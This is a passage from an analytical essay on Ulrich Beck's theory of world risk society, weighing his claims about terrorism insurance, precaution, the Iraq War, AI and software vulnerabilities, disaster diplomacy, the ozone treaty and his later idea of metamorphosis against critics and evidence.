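In the example of the burning houses, the federal programme deals with the £2 billion fire but not with the unknown odds or the arsonist. Insurers have tried to reduce their ignorance with models, and Global Finance's *Holes in the Safety Net* describes one that estimates losses and casualties for thirty kinds of attack, from conventional bombs to nuclear weapons. These estimates don't cover how often attacks will happen, which is harder to predict than the damage. The same article reports that insurers generally considered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks uninsurable and excluded them from most policies. Snape (2026), in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop*, adds that cyberterrorism and policy exclusions can leave businesses exposed even with the federal programme in place.

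Beck was therefore wrong about terrorism in general and close to right about the weapons of mass destruction he named in the lecture. He devoted a chapter of *World at Risk* to the objections, "The Insurance Principle: Criticism and Counter-Criticism". The lecture calls the consequences of global risks "in principle incalculable", but the book's introduction makes the weaker claim that the conditions for calculating and managing risk "break down in part". The evidence from insurance supports the weaker claim.

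### Precaution and the Iraq War

If nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterwards, the alternative is to prevent it. Beck draws this argument from François Ewald's essay "The Return of Descartes's Malicious Demon", published in Baker and Simon's *Embracing Risk*. Society once let people take risks and compensated the victims, but under the logic of precaution it tries to prevent harm, including harm from dangers "whose existence has not been proven".

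The demon in Ewald's title comes from the *Meditations*, in which Descartes imagines an all-powerful deceiver to find out which of his beliefs he can doubt. Ewald asks decision-makers to doubt in the same way. Before acting, they must consider what they don't know and what they dread, and "imagine the worst possible" outcome of an apparently innocent undertaking. But while Descartes stops doubting when he reaches the certainty of his own existence, a cautious official has no such stopping point, since it is always possible to imagine something worse. Beck says that the boundary between rationality and hysteria becomes blurred as a result.

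In Beck's example, the Iraq War of 2003, the invading governments could not know whether terrorists would get hold of chemical or nuclear weapons. They might invade over a danger that did not exist, or hold back and let terrorists acquire the weapons because governments had done nothing on the grounds that nothing could be known. Beck concludes that deciding not to act was "equally based on not-knowing" and just as risky.

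The first half of this conclusion is right, and it effectively answers anyone who thinks doing nothing is automatically the cautious choice. The second half doesn't follow. Two options can both be uncertain without being equally dangerous, and nobody can know that the odds are equal if they can't be calculated. Precaution also doesn't clearly favor either option. A government that must imagine the worst consequence of leaving Iraq alone must also imagine the worst consequence of invading it, so precaution rules out both. Beck comes close to admitting this in *World at Risk*, where he observes that many decisions are choices between risky alternatives, such as climate change and new nuclear power stations.

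Iraq is also a doubtful case of not-knowing, which Beck reserves for ignorance that more research may not remove. Nobody could predict what terrorists would do, but whether Iraq had stockpiles of weapons for them to obtain was an ordinary factual question. United Nations inspectors were investigating it in the months before the invasion, and the governments would have learned more by waiting.

Aradau and van Munster agree that precaution explains a good deal about the "war on terror". Their examples of precaution include the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the targeting of Muslim communities and the indefinite detention of terrorism suspects in Britain. They object that Beck stresses what governments can't know, while the governments waging this war showed "an insatiable quest for knowledge" through profiling, surveillance and intelligence. Beck could reply that ignorance drives the quest,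 since officials who fear an unknown attacker will want to know everything about everyone. That seems plausible, and he does say that not-knowing makes society insist all the more on control. But he says little about the methods officials use, which determine whom the authorities watch or lock up.

### Artificial intelligence and the "individualization of war"

Beck mentions artificial intelligence in passing. After discussing BSE, he says that genetic technology, nanotechnology and robotics are opening a "Pandora's box". He then warns that people are beginning to combine genetic modification, communications technology and artificial intelligence, and that these technologies undermine the state's monopoly on the use of force. He says they will allow "an individualization of war" unless effective global measures are taken soon.

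Beck doesn't explain the phrase, but it presumably means that individuals or small groups could do damage that once required an army. The warning connects the two kinds of catastrophe that his abstract separates, because researchers develop these technologies for their benefits and someone else may use them to attack. He gives no example or mechanism and doesn't say what the global measures should be. The remark is brief and covers several technologies, and he doesn't develop it into a theory of AI.

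Global measures on AI remain weak in late 2026. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the United States and China did not, and it sets no deadlines or common risk limits (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

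Vulpe, Rughiniș and colleagues later used Beck's general theory in *AI and cybersecurity* to analyse articles on those subjects in the magazine *WIRED*. They found several of Beck's themes, including global risks, changes in public trust and the shifting of risk onto individuals. They also found that the magazine favoured technical solutions and gave little room to ordinary people or non-Western voices. This second finding, which concerns who gets to define a risk, is more informative because researchers who use Beck's categories are likely to find his themes.

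In *When vulnerability becomes an asset*, a short letter to *AI & Society*, Jong (2026) proposes a revision to Beck's account. The risks Beck described spread far from their source, but the weakness that caused them stayed in one place, so someone who found it could remove it. Radioactive fallout crossed borders, for example, while the faulty reactor stayed where engineers could repair it. Safety work relied on this. At a chemical plant, designers made sure that the hose from a lorry carrying hydrochloric acid would fit only the correct tank.

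Jong argues that software is different because knowledge of a flaw can spread beyond the system that contains the flaw. Jong calls such flaws "disembedded vulnerabilities". People copy and sell this knowledge, and a "zero-day", a flaw with no fix yet, can sell for millions of dollars. AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, which helps defenders but also gives attackers new opportunities.

The contrast with older technology is a little too sharp. A saboteur could always use knowledge of a dike's weak point, but he had to go there, and the knowledge was useful against only one dike. A flaw in widely used software exposes every machine that runs it, and an attacker can exploit it from another continent. Repairs spread just as easily, so much depends on whether defenders install them before attackers strike. Jong offers no data on which usually happens first.

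## How shared danger is supposed to force cooperation

Beck gave the London lecture mainly to argue that global dangers may also do some good. He sees three possible reactions to them: denial (which he thinks modern culture encourages), apathy and transformation. He hopes for transformation, and the "cosmopolitan moment" is the opportunity for it. The underlying idea comes from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who held that freedom lies in the ability to begin something new. A shock makes people stop taking familiar arrangements for granted, and strangers who then act together across borders begin something new in this sense.

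Beck's list of reactions is too short. A voter who responds to terrorism by demanding more police and fewer immigrants isn't denying the danger, resigning himself to it, or cooperating across borders. Beck allowed for this in 2008, when he listed xenophobia and a retreat into the nation as possible responses. The historian Gijs Mom points out that some people even enjoy danger, in activities such as hot-rodding and Alpine climbing. He makes the point in *Revisiting Risk Society* (2011), a collection of essays by Culver, Egner and colleagues that grew out of a meeting with Beck in Munich.

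### The six components

Beck asks whether his hope is "anything more than wishful thinking" and answers with six components of the cosmopolitan moment, which overlap a good deal.

*Involuntary enlightenment* means that people learn something from a disaster that nobody set out to teach them. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, television showed the world a poor and largely black America that broadcasters usually ignored. Beck thinks no party or social movement could have achieved this. He explains how danger creates a public by drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1927 that people stay indifferent to political decisions until the consequences trouble them. Beck reasons that if the consequences cross borders, the public that worries about them will too.

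*Enforced communication* means that danger makes people deal with others they would rather ignore. Nobody can build a power station without protests from the neighbours, or explore for oil without scrutiny from international campaigners. Beck calls this "involuntary democratization", which is a slight overstatement, since a company can answer its critics without giving them any say in the decision.

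*Political catharsis* is the power of shared grief to overcome old hatreds. After earthquakes struck Turkey and Greece in 1999, a Turkish television reporter in Athens marvelled that "tears would become our common language". Beck also cites the peace in Aceh, Indonesia, and the opening of the border in Kashmir, which both followed disasters.

*Enforced cosmopolitanism* depends on a distinction between an ideal and a fact. For Kant, cosmopolitanism was a duty to put the world in order, which people could accept or neglect. What Beck calls cosmopolitanization happens to people whether they approve or not. A driver in Munich affects the life of a fisherman on a low-lying coast through the climate, even if neither has ever thought of the other. Beck admits that cosmopolitanism loses "much of its ethical attractiveness" when it is forced on people. His argument also has a gap, because the driver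 can know all about the fisherman and still do nothing. In *Beck, Asia and second modernity*, Calhoun argues that Beck still needs to separate his moral goals more clearly from his analysis of what is happening.

Global risk is also a *wake-up call* about the failure of government. Beck says that Chernobyl, the Asian financial crisis, 11 September and Katrina all made people ask whether events had refuted the neoliberal idea of a minimal state. After Katrina, Barack Obama, then a senator, complained that officials seemed to assume every American could fill a car with $100 worth of petrol and pay for a hotel by credit card. Chernobyl is an odd example, because the Soviet state was far from minimal.

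The last component, *alternative government*, matters most to Beck, and it is the only one that comes with a political strategy.

### Cosmopolitan realpolitik

Beck starts from the premise that no nation can cope with its problems alone. He also thinks that states have lost power to businesses that can move their money around the world, and that states can win it back by cooperating. If a company threatens to leave unless a government cuts its taxes, a government acting alone may have to give in. But if all the likely destinations have agreed on the same rate, the company would save no tax by moving. Beck calls such agreements "golden handcuffs" because each state gives up some freedom but gains more control over its own affairs. He argues that global risks help states regain power because they discredit the investors whose decisions contributed to them and rouse "that sleeping giant the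 consumer".

Beck calls this policy cosmopolitan realpolitik. Traditional realpolitik assumes that a state must pursue national interests by national means. Beck has states pursue the same interests through international cooperation. His argument is stronger than the hope for catharsis because it doesn't require governments to be generous.

Beck shows why states would gain from cooperating as a group, but not why any one of them would do its share rather than leave the work to the others. All countries may be better off if emissions fall, yet each does best if the others make the cuts.

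Beck accuses social scientists of methodological nationalism and compares them, as he does governments, to the drunk searching under the street lamp. *Emancipatory catastrophism* (Beck, 2015) proposes that they study a "community of risk" instead of single nations. Such a community includes both the people who take a decision and the people abroad who suffer from it. With climate change, he writes, these two groups "belong to different worlds". A researcher who compares inequality within Germany with inequality within Bangladesh will miss the harm that German emissions do to people in Bangladesh.

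This is good advice for research, but it doesn't show that states have become as helpless as the drunk. Jarvis (2007), in *Theorizing Risk*, complains that discussion of Beck has been mostly abstract, and checks the theory against evidence on how globalization affects individuals and the state. The banking crisis soon tested it again. Beck conceded in 2008 that during the bank rescues in the European Union and elsewhere, individual states seemed to be doing what each judged best, "not really in collaboration". Governments that can buy large banks at short notice evidently still have a good deal of power. Small countries fit Beck's theory better. Iceland, for example, needed emergency help from the International Monetary Fund.

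### What the earthquakes and the tsunami did

Researchers who study "disaster diplomacy" examine whether disasters lead hostile parties to cooperate, which is a fairly direct test of catharsis. Greece and Turkey are their best-known case. On 17 August 1999 an earthquake at Izmit killed more than 17,000 people in Turkey, and on 7 September another killed 143 in Athens. Each country sent rescuers to the other. According to *Greece-Turkey Disaster Diplomacy from Disaster Risk Reduction*, people queued to give blood, some offered their kidneys to survivors, and Greece's largest newspaper wrote "We all are Turks". Over the next decade the two governments signed dozens of agreements, compared with nineteen in all the years before, and trade between the countries grew about sixfold.

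Beck writes that the earthquakes reconciled enemies who had been feuding for 180 years. The feud was not that continuous, since Greece and Turkey signed a treaty of friendship in 1930 and joined NATO together in 1952. More importantly, the reconciliation began before the earthquakes. The foreign ministers, George Papandreou and Ismail Cem, exchanged letters in May and June 1999 and set up a working group on tourism, the environment, crime and other less contentious matters. Ker-Lindsay (2000), in *Greek-Turkish rapprochement*, therefore disputes that the joint relief effort caused the thaw. Later researchers agree that the earthquakes did not create the thaw but sped it up, by giving politicians public support for what they were already doing. The territorial disputes in the Aegean remained unsolved. When earthquakes hit southern Turkey in February 2023, Greece was again among the first to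 help, but Stelgias, in *Momentary Partners*, stresses that the diplomatic effect was limited.

The example also doesn't fit well with Beck's theory. Earthquakes aren't man-made, and these had already happened, whereas he defines risk as the anticipation of a catastrophe. Joint preparation for future disasters is closer to what he means. After 1999, Greece and Turkey planned a joint response unit with forty members from each side, among other measures, but *Greece-Turkey Disaster Diplomacy from Disaster Risk Reduction* concludes that such work did not significantly influence relations between the two countries.

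Beck might have done better to use an earlier event, the 1996 crisis in which Greece and Turkey nearly went to war over two uninhabited islets. Some researchers date the thaw in relations from the aftermath of that crisis. If they are right, fear of war may have started the reconciliation that grief later helped along. This would resemble the Cold War, which Beck did use as an example in 2008, when the threat of nuclear annihilation led hostile blocs to find new ways of cooperating.

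Aceh and Sri Lanka offer something close to a controlled comparison, because the tsunami of 26 December 2004 struck both after decades of civil conflict. In Aceh, where separatist rebels had fought the Indonesian government for three decades, it killed some 170,000 people, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. The two sides made peace within a year. The rebels disarmed, and Aceh was to keep 70 per cent of the revenue from its natural resources. *Peace in the wake of disaster?* (Le Billon and Waizenegger, 2007) reports that the fighting in Sri Lanka escalated within a year of the tsunami. The war there ended only with the rebels' defeat.

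The tsunami cannot by itself explain the opposite outcomes in Aceh and Sri Lanka. In Aceh, secret peace talks had begun on 24 December, two days before the wave, as Humanitarian Practice Network's *Disaster diplomacy in Aceh* points out. *Rebel groups as predatory organizations* traces much of the difference to money. Sri Lanka's Tamil Tiger rebels had lucrative sources of support abroad, so their leaders had little reason to compromise and saw relief aid as a threat.

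The disaster still mattered. CMI (2020), the organization of the Aceh mediator Martti Ahtisaari, calls it an important factor in the peace. Many of the negotiators had lost relatives or friends, and the talks opened with a minute's silence. The European Union also made aid conditional on progress. Grief and the prospect of aid pushed the parties towards a settlement, but they were already open to one before the disaster. The catharsis Beck describes does occur in such cases, but he overstates its effect.

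### The ozone treaty

The lecture opens with the story of CFCs, which would be much better evidence for Beck's case if he continued it. He stops at Rowland and Molina's 1974 hypothesis, before governments acted on it.

Rowland and Molina reasoned that CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and is then free to destroy another, so a small amount of gas does a lot of damage. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first committed them to halving their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty.

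The Montreal Protocol has worked. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, if countries keep to the rules.

The case of the ozone hole is very close to what Beck describes. The danger came from a useful product, and people couldn't see the hole themselves, so they learned of it from scientists and satellite images. Governments on both sides of the Cold War acted because they expected future skin cancers, before researchers had settled what was causing the ozone loss over Antarctica.

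However, shared danger was only one of the reasons countries cooperated on CFCs. A fairly small number of companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were feasible. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. These provisions addressed free-riding, which Beck overlooks in his argument about realpolitik.

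Climate change lacks most of these advantages, so it matters that Beck confuses it with ozone loss in his opening passage. Global warming comes chiefly from carbon dioxide, which almost every branch of the economy emits. The treaty did slow warming as a side benefit, by cutting the heat-trapping CFCs. But many of the chemicals that replaced them, called HFCs, also trap heat, and governments had to amend the treaty again in 2016 to cut those.

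In 2008 Beck conceded that the perception of global risk "works only for a short time", because it legitimizes political action only while the mass media cover the risk. The ozone treaty suggests a way around this problem. Governments wrote limits into law while people were worried, and the limits held after newspapers had turned to other subjects. Fear may be enough to get an agreement signed, but maintaining it takes money and enforcement, about which Beck says little.

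### Who has reason to cooperate

In the lecture, Beck repeats his older claim that exposure to risk "is replacing class as the principal inequality". A few pages later, he uses the tsunami and Katrina to illustrate what he calls the first law of world risk society, that "catastrophic risk follows the poor". The second claim considerably weakens the first, because if poverty largely determines who is in danger, exposure to risk has not replaced class.

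Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, pressed this point a month after Katrina. In *Risk Society*, Beck had written that "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". Mythen answers that the wealthy can usually buy their way out of danger, while many poor people in New Orleans had no transport out of the city. He also quotes the sociologist Alan Scott's remark that smog is hierarchical too, as long as some places have less of it. Beck had argued that risks return like a boomerang to harm those who produce them, but Mythen thinks they seldom do.

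Beck expects people to cooperate because nobody can escape the danger, so anyone who can escape has less reason to join in. In *Revisiting Risk Society*, Lawrence Culver notes that Bavaria is already planning for changes in rain, snowmelt and river flow, with resources that Bangladesh does not have. Rich countries do the most damage to the climate and can best afford to adapt, so the countries whose cooperation is most needed are among those with the least reason to cooperate.

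Egner objects to Beck's summary of his position, "cooperate or fail". She finds it "rather optimistic, if not naïve", and a western, perhaps even German, idea. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Germany turned sharply against nuclear power, while France, Sweden, the United States and even Japan took milder positions. If wealthy countries with similar values can't agree on what the danger is, all cultures seem unlikely to share a view of it. She also asks who decides what counts as failing, and for whom.

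At the Munich meeting, Beck answered that the problems are global, so people must build new ways of cooperating "or we will all fail". This doesn't address her objection that "we" may not all fail, or not at the same time. In the same collection, the literary scholar Cheryl Lousley worries about the word "enforced". She argues that it leaves people no political choice, although some can clearly still produce risks and pass them on to others. Beck replied that social theory is too preoccupied with how power reproduces itself, and that global risk disturbs this process. Both can be right, since global risk may unsettle the powerful without removing them.

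### When fear works the other way

Beck raises the most serious objection himself. He says that most people seem to choose security over freedom when they can't have both, and that even democracies have become more willing to break the ban on torture. He can imagine Western states that are both authoritarian and "totally ineffective". He also warns that governments use the language of peace and human rights to justify invasions, and his latest example is the Iraq War. He wants to separate true cosmopolitanism from this fake kind but admits this is hard.

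Mythen gives examples of the first danger. The American government relabelled prisoners at Guantánamo Bay as "enemy combatants" to justify denying them basic rights, and British ministers proposed keeping everyone's phone and email records for at least a year. People also directed their fear of terrorism at groups that were already unpopular, such as asylum seekers. In contrast, Mythen cites the millions who marched against the war, though they failed to stop it.

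Beck replies that risk is ambivalent, and that the ruse of history can become a "ruse of unreason". This is honest, but if his theory allows for both cooperation and repression, he should say when to expect each. He begins to do so in his 2008 lecture. The German jurist Carl Schmitt had connected the state of emergency with an enemy who attacks the nation from outside. Beck objects that climate change and financial crises come from inside modern society, so there is no enemy to fight. On this view, catastrophes that arise as side effects should favour cooperation, while terrorism should favour repression. The ozone treaty and the "war on terror" fit this pattern, but the Asian financial crisis does not. By Beck's own account it led to violence against minorities, which suggests that people who want an enemy can find one even in a financial crisis.

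### From cosmopolitan moment to metamorphosis

Beck reworked the argument again in a July 2014 lecture in Seoul, which became *Emancipatory catastrophism*. The title refers to his claim that bad things can have good side effects, whereas *Risk Society* had described the harm done by useful products. He set out three stages. First, the expectation of a global catastrophe violates norms that people hold sacred. This causes an "anthropological shock", which permanently marks their memory. The shock can then lead to a "social catharsis", in which people connect things they had thought of separately and come to expect new standards of justice.

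Katrina is again the main example, but Beck no longer claims that television pictures enlightened the country within days, as he did in 2006. In the later version, scholars and activists do this over several years, by linking floods to the history of American racism and both of these to climate justice. Beck now insists that catharsis depends on "carrier groups" who work out who the victims are and who is to blame, and that it does not happen automatically. This answers part of Lousley's complaint, because it gives people an active role again. It is also more plausible than the claim that pictures can enlighten a country by themselves.

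Beck's evidence, however, is mostly a growing academic literature on floods and injustice, which shows that researchers changed their minds but not that poor districts became safer. His later claim is also much easier to defend and promises much less. In 2006 he expected danger to draw states into cooperation. By 2014 it is enough that people see reform as urgent and possible, "even if it fails at conferences and in politics".

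Beck was expanding these ideas into a book when he died on 1 January 2015. Elisabeth Beck-Gernsheim, John Thompson and Albert Gröber completed the manuscript, and *The Metamorphosis of the World* came out in 2016. By "metamorphosis" Beck means an unplanned change that alters how people see the world before they notice it happening. In the book, he has come to put more hope in alliances of cities, and in young people who have grown up connected across borders, than in national governments. He also gives the media a larger role than before.

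In his 2018 review article *The Metamorphosis of the World*, which shares its main title with Beck's book, Mythen welcomes the new ideas but doubts that they overcome the old obstacles. He questions whether Katrina or Beck's other American case, the New York waterfront, did anything to redistribute wealth or security. Many people who worry about the environment lack the time or money to act, and the oil, gas and transport industries have strong reasons to resist. In Beck's own account, metamorphosis can create new solidarity or deepen existing divisions.
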